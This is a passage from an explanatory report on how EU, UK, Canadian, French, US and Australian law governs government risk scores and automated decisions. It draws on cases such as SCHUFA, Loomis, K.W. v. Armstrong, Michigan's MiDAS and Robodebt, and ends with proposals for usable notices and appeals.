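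Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. The Act classes other tools that police or prison authorities use to predict offending as high-risk. A prison misconduct score fits this category imperfectly, and less well than a violence score would, because some misconduct, such as refusing an officer's order, usually isn't a crime.

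The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. A public body that uses the system must assign competent overseers, assess the effects on fundamental rights, register its use and inform the people it makes decisions about. Law enforcement entries go in a part of the EU's register that the public can't see.

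These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. McGinley's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* reports that Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The listed uses now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*. The ban on crime prediction from profiling already applies, but compliance with the high-risk duties can't be measured yet. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring their older systems into line.

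The Act has an exemption much like the American one. A listed system isn't high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption doesn't cover most risk scores. A supplier that claims the exemption must register the system. EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act simplification position* reports that Parliament wanted to keep this registration but require less detail. Disability organisations consider the result a weaker but still important protection, because outsiders can learn that the exempted system exists.

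National regulators will enforce the Act. Breaking a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already restricts some of these systems. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Agencies could once respond to Article 22 simply by saying that an official made the decision and the software only supplied a score.

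SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank turned her down. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described the method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

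The court's main reason was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA knew but would have no duty to tell her. An agency that buys scores from a contractor could easily create the same gap.

The phrase "draws strongly" resembles OMB's "a principal basis", but a regulator or court decides whether it applies. To show that its officials don't draw strongly on a score, an agency would need evidence of how often they depart from it, a figure HHS has not published. It is less clear how far the ruling applies when a single agency both produces the score and makes the decision, because that agency can explain both.

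Article 22 protects individuals, so it wouldn't help a museum that lost a grant. It also doesn't cover prisons when they are carrying out criminal sentences. A separate EU directive applies there and similarly limits fully automated decisions.

### Britain's transparency records and its 2025 law

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the closest of these schemes to the American inventory. Government departments, and some of the public bodies they sponsor, must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record describes what the tool does, how it fits into the decision, what data it uses, and how staff oversee it, in far more detail than the American inventory gives.

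But the standard isn't a law, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The government made it compulsory for departments in February 2024. By January 2025 they and other bodies had published only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which criticised the slow progress. The number has grown since, but without a list of all the tools that need a record, nobody outside government can work out how many are missing.

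The UK kept the GDPR's limits on automated decisions after it left the EU, then loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A public body no longer needs consent, a contract or specific legal authority before it lets software make a significant decision about someone. It must instead tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, including health data.

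These rules apply only if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so their reach depends on what counts as meaningful. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator requires a person with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can override it. The Los Angeles caseworkers who couldn't tell good chatbot advice from bad might not have met that standard, even though each of them chose the final answer.

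The UKRI-funded network that rejected half its applicants before anyone read their proposals would have trouble claiming that a human was involved in those rejections. It could argue that missing out on £50,000 for a pilot project isn't a significant enough effect. The transparency standard probably wouldn't have applied, because a university runs the network.

### Three systems under the four sets of rules

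The table assumes that a national public body in each place runs the system.

| | Canada | France | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant screen | Covered, even if staff make the final check | Notice and explanation if the refusal rests on the flag | Probably not high-risk, since research grants aren't essential benefits | Transparency record. Data law helps individuals refused without meaningful review |
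| Prison score | Covered if new or significantly changed since April 2020 | Covered, but security exceptions may apply | Probably high-risk from December 2027 if it predicts violence | Transparency record, with possible security exemptions |
| Crisis-call analyser | Covered if sending help counts as an administrative decision | Doubtful, because a welfare check may not be a formal decision | High-risk from December 2027 if it helps to send emergency services | Transparency record. Strict limits on fully automated decisions using health data |

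Canada's trigger covers the grant screen most reliably, and the EU's best fits live analysis of crisis calls. A list of purposes like the EU's is easy to apply to uses its drafters thought of, such as sending ambulances, but they don't seem to have thought of a government checking research proposals for ideology. A general trigger like Canada's can cover unexpected uses, but the questionnaire must then rate them sensibly. The employment insurance assessment shows that a department can reach the lowest impact level by answering favourably about its own software.

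If the crisis-call analyser ran only after calls, to evaluate responders' performance, it would be hard to classify under any of these rules. That may be appropriate if the results never affect a caller. If the VA later used the same scores to decide whom to call back, the Canadian rules would require a new assessment because the system's purpose would have changed. The EU Act would probably still not treat the software as emergency triage, but if it inferred callers' feelings from their voices, it might count as emotion recognition, which is another high-risk use.

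## Notice, reasons and appeal

The United States has no general rule like France's that an agency must tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. Americans who want notice, reasons or a hearing usually have to rely on due process, the constitutional duty to give fair procedure before government takes away liberty or property. Judges first ask whether the person stands to lose a liberty or property interest that the Constitution protects and, if so, how much procedure the government owes her. Many people affected by flags and scores have no such interest, so a due process claim would fail however bad the software was.

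### The protected interest and the *Mathews* test

Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a person has a property interest in a benefit if existing rules entitle her to it, but not if she merely hopes to get it. Someone already receiving disability benefits has a property interest in them, because officials may stop paying only if she no longer meets the legal conditions. Liberty mainly means freedom from physical restraint, and people in prison have a narrower version of it.

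In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out the test for how much procedure a person should get. Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected medical reports and told him it thought he had recovered. He disagreed in writing, but the payments stopped without a hearing, so he sued. The court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. It ruled against him because disability benefits don't depend on financial need, the decision to stop his rested mostly on medical reports, and he could have had a hearing later. But the wait for that hearing was more than a year, and Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had already lost its home and furniture.

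Judges don't put numbers into this test, but an invented example shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 people's benefits a year, and a human check of each file would cost $100 and catch half the mistakes. The checks would cost $1 million a year. They would prevent 100 mistakes at $10,000 each if 2 percent of the decisions were wrong, and 2,000 at $500 each if 40 percent were. A judge can't estimate this even roughly if the agency has never measured its errors.

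The reversal rate also depends on the denominator. In Eldridge's case, one side cited a rate of 58.6 percent, counting only people who had pursued their appeals as far as a hearing. The other cited 3.3 percent, comparing the reversals at that stage with all the agency's denials. Relying on the low figure means assuming that every decision nobody appealed was correct. That assumption is doubtful when the people affected are ill, and even more doubtful when they don't know that software flagged them.

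### An applicant, a grantee, a prisoner and a caller

If an AI screen rejects a researcher's grant application, she has no property interest in the grant, because the agency was free to turn her down. She can still sue over discrimination by race or viewpoint, which doesn't require a property interest, but she would first have to find out that her application was flagged, and Credal doesn't notify applicants directly. Someone applying for a benefit with fixed eligibility rules has a stronger claim to a property interest. The Supreme Court has never settled whether such applicants have one, but many lower courts have found that they do.

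A grantee has a stronger claim than a rejected applicant if the agency may end her award only on certain grounds. But judges are wary of treating every government contract as constitutional property, partly because people can normally sue for breach of contract. If a court did treat her grant as property, the *Mathews* test would favour her. She may have given up a salary to do the project, a one-paragraph summary is an unreliable basis for cancelling it, and the agency could easily send her its reasons and wait two weeks for a reply. The whaling museum could have explained the word "inclusive" in a few lines. McMahon decided the humanities cases on other grounds, so her ruling doesn't settle what notice a grantee should get.

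Prisoners face a harder test. In the US Supreme Court case *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), a Hawaii inmate complained that a disciplinary committee had refused to hear his witnesses before it put him in segregation for 30 days. The justices held that he had no protected interest, because segregation did not impose an "atypical and significant hardship" compared with ordinary prison life. A move from a minimum- to a medium-security federal prison would probably fail this test too, even though it can mean a cell instead of a dormitory, because both are part of ordinary prison life.

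Ten years later, in *Wilkinson v. Austin*, the US Supreme Court (2005) found such a hardship at Ohio's "supermax" prison, where inmates had almost no human contact, stayed indefinitely and lost their eligibility for parole. But the justices approved Ohio's procedures. The state gave an inmate a summary of the facts against him, a chance to object and a short statement of reasons, and officials at several levels could each stop the transfer. It did not have to let him call witnesses. These safeguards would help someone contest a score, but the Constitution guarantees them only near the top of the security scale. If a bad weight in BRAVO sent people to medium security instead of low, they could probably challenge the placement only through the bureau's own grievance procedure.

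A crisis-line caller can't get notice before an emergency visit because the delay might kill her. If police enter her home, the main constraint on them is the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. *Case v. Montana*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2026, involved a man whose former girlfriend called the police after he threatened suicide on the phone. The Court held that officers may enter a home without a warrant or probable cause if they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be.

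The justices did not have to consider software. A flag that is right 1.6 percent of the time, like those on the hypothetical crisis line, should not be enough by itself. But the officer at the door would probably know only that the crisis line had reported an imminent risk, and could reasonably believe it. The caller might never learn that a score had prompted the report.

### What Wisconsin, Houston and Idaho kept secret

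A person with a protected interest can't appeal effectively without knowing how the government reached its decision. Courts addressed this problem in three American cases and reached different results.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation partly because COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, had rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the scores were calculated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no violation of due process in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

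Checking the answers would catch an arrest that belonged to someone else, but it wouldn't show whether Northpointe had given arrests too much weight. Wisconsin also had not yet tested the tool on its own population. The justices limited the score's role in sentencing and required written warnings about the secret weights, the lack of a Wisconsin study, possible racial disparities and the need for continued monitoring. These warnings tell a judge that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. A law journal article, *Algorithmic Injustice*, criticises the court for failing to protect defendants' due process rights.

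The Houston school district paid a software company, SAS, for a secret rating of each teacher, which estimated how much the teacher had raised pupils' test scores. The district aimed to remove at least 85 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. The cutoff was −2.00, so a teacher at −2.01 fell into a different category from one at −1.99. The district never verified the ratings. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the underlying code than any teacher would get.

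The district also admitted that it wouldn't promptly correct known mistakes. To change one teacher's data, it had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared the teachers to air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests they couldn't repeat because the samples no longer existed. He let the procedural claim go to trial. He wrote that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that if a secret method denies due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it.

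The judge rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A school district could therefore dismiss teachers on a fairly weak measure as long as the teachers could check the calculation. The case settled later in 2017, when the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

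The Idaho plaintiffs were adults with developmental disabilities who used Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, to pay for care outside institutions. When the state cut their budgets in 2011, officials told their lawyers that the formula was a trade secret, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented them. The formula turned out to be simple arithmetic. For one woman, the software started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for other needs.

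The data behind those amounts were poor. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) reports that the state started with 3,512 records but built the tool on 733, because many of the others were wrong or incomplete. One record listed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool would give 10 to 15 percent of participants too little, but never checked the actual share. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers had increased 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask for this, so the figure probably overstates the tool's overall error rate, but it is still a strong reason to keep the reviewers.

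Judge Lynn Winmill found that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers to improve the tool and test it regularly, and to define the vague "health and safety" standard that decided appeals. The state also had to give reasons for refusals, ensure that each person had a competent helper, and let participants use the scoring booklet at hearings. Until then, participants could look at the booklet but not copy it or submit it as evidence, so they could not prove that it contained a mistake.

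The three cases differ partly in how much the score mattered. Loomis's judge said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, while Idaho's software set a budget and Houston made low scores an official ground for dismissal. The evidence of error was also much stronger in Idaho. Loomis wanted a new sentence, which required clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on something improper. The plaintiffs in the other two cases wanted the government to change a policy that affected thousands of people, so they didn't have to show that their own scores were wrong. This difference favours group lawsuits, because a person who can't see the formula can rarely prove that it changed her result.

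Winning in court did not fix Idaho's system. By 2023 the state wanted to use a new assessment, whose publisher refused to let participants see the manual "under any circumstances" (US District Court for the District of Idaho, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2023). The manual was for sale on the publisher's website. The judge denied the state's attempt to keep its procedures secret (ACLU of Idaho, 2023). The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up, but the state had yet to introduce a fair system, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

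### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. It created some of the mismatches itself, because it could spread a worker's earnings evenly across a quarter even if she had worked for only part of it. It then sent her a short questionnaire, often to an online account that she had stopped using when her benefits ended. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system found her guilty of fraud. The agency demanded that she repay the benefits with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

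Michigan later admitted that no human had double-checked the computer's unemployment fraud findings, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found a 93 percent error rate. In a larger count, which Robert Charette described in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, 85 percent of the 40,195 cases decided by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the 22,589 cases with some human involvement. Human involvement seems to have helped a lot, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. A 44 percent error rate is still indefensible for fraud findings.

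*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 40,000 people were falsely accused. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and when they challenged the findings, the state had no evidence. The agency changed the system in 2015, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to notify people of accusations and give them time to respond. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began, a judge gave final approval to the main compensation, a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

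That is fewer than one in ten of the people the state wrongly accused. A 2019 ruling by the state's highest court on filing deadlines had excluded most of the others, who got back the money the state had taken but no share of the settlement. A person who doesn't understand an accusation, or never sees it, is likely to miss the deadline to sue over it. Four claimants who sued the system's contractors settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

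### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, it compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the agency divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

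Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The calculation is right only for people whose income hardly changes, who are much less likely to need unemployment benefits for part of a year.

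In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaging alone gave it no legal basis for demanding her money. A judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million. An ordinary error rate would understate the problem, because although some of these people may have owed something, the agency hadn't shown it.

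The government began refunds in 2020, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement with a further A$112 million, less than A$300 a person. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, found that officials had gone ahead despite legal advice that the scheme needed a change in the law. Victims then reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, almost six years after it had stopped raising debts by averaging.

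Both agencies made the accused person disprove a guess. Their systems treated a mismatch as proof, when it was only a good reason to ask questions. Sending a demand took the agencies almost no effort, while answering it could mean finding payslips from an employer that had closed years before. The agencies could more easily have got the missing facts, by asking employers for the actual weekly figures. They should have borne the burden of proof, and they shouldn't have counted a person's silence as evidence.

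### Citron's case for technological due process

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argues that American law has one set of protections for individual decisions, mainly notice and a hearing, and another for general rules, mainly publication and public comment. Software can escape both, because a programmer who translates a policy into code may change the policy without anyone publishing the change, and the code then decides thousands of cases without a hearing. Her main example is Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

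Citron wants systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. Hearing officers would have to explain how far they relied on the software, and would get training in automation bias. Agencies would publish their code and test it before use. She also thinks judges can undervalue these safeguards if they apply *Mathews* to one claimant at a time. Spending $50,000 on an expert to save one person's $2,000 benefit looks wasteful, but if the same fault affects 5,000 people, the expert costs $10 for each of them.

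MiDAS and Robodebt support Citron's argument about cost in "Technological Due Process" (2008), because an early test on a few hundred old files would have cost far less than the settlements. Publishing code is less useful now than it was in 2008, because a language model's code doesn't show why the model gave a particular answer. An audit trail matters more, since the model can also give different answers to the same input.

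### Delay, cost and gaming

More procedure can also hurt the people it is meant to help. The US Supreme Court observed in Eldridge's case that money spent on hearings may come out of what is available for deserving claimants. The Court expected most people to ask for a hearing if their payments continued until the decision, whether or not they had a good case.

This is a serious objection to giving every flag the same procedure. It would make no sense for REACH VET to send a veteran formal notice and wait for his objections before a clinician telephones him. The objection is weak when an agency is about to take something away and there is no emergency. Idaho's experience also suggests that reducing procedure can cost more than it saves. By March 2016 the state had spent four years in court defending notices that didn't explain its cuts, and the judge ordered it to pay $400,234 of the other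 side's legal fees.

The other worry is that people who know the rules will game them. The publisher of Idaho's first assessment warned of "teaching to the test", and Winmill accepted that the concern was real. He thought the state could deal with it by releasing only the scoring pages a person needed and restricting what she could do with them. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in February 2025, after a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person can see.

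The risk that people will game a published rule depends on what the rule measures. Publishing the federal points table for prisoners does little harm, because a prisoner can't change his age or an old conviction. But a grant applicant can easily delete a flagged word such as "equity", and a fraud investigator has good reason not to announce which claims she will check next month. Once an agency accuses a particular person, though, it can show her the evidence in her own case without revealing how it selects other cases.

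### What a usable notice would contain

A long notice can still fail to explain a decision. In 2014 Winmill rejected an Idaho notice because it listed several factors that might have affected a budget without identifying which ones had, according to The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). The state's far better 2023 proposal would have given each person every item in the assessment, the rating on each item, the key to the ratings, the services the state assumed they would use, and the price of each service. The EU court held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but that telling someone how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

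A usable notice would have to include:

- what the agency has decided or proposes to do, when it takes effect, and which official is responsible;
- the software's name and its output, with the threshold for a score or the exact question for a flag;
- the records or text that the software used and where they came from, so that the person can correct them;
- the factors that counted most and the corrections that would change the result;
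- how often the system is wrong in similar cases, or a plain admission that nobody has measured it;
- how to object, by when, where to get free help, and whether payments continue in the meantime.

A one-page notice could show the 24-year-old prisoner with 14 points that the limit for minimum security is 11 and that eight of his points come from his age. Proof of a high school diploma would remove two points, leaving him at 12, still above the limit. But if staff had also wrongly recorded recent drug abuse, correcting both entries would bring him to 11 and change his security level. He could use the notice to judge whether an appeal was worth filing.

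A language model has no such table, but the agency could still supply the prompt, its definition of the key term, the text given to the model and the model's answer. It should also give a reason written by an official who has read the file, instead of relying on the model's explanation.

The notice also has to arrive in time. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (May 2025), the Supreme Court considered Venezuelan detainees whom the government wanted to deport as gang members. Officials had been using a points form to judge membership, which set the threshold at eight points and gave four for certain tattoos. The Court held that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to object, was not enough.

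Someone with the power to change the result has to read the objection. Idaho's hearing officers could send a case back but couldn't change a budget themselves. Many participants couldn't have written an objection anyway. Almost 39 percent had no legal guardian, and one service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice.

A crisis-line caller would need to receive notice after the emergency. Within a few days of a police visit, the VA could write to her, quote the words that triggered the flag, and give her the phone number of someone who could remove the flag from her record if it was a mistake.
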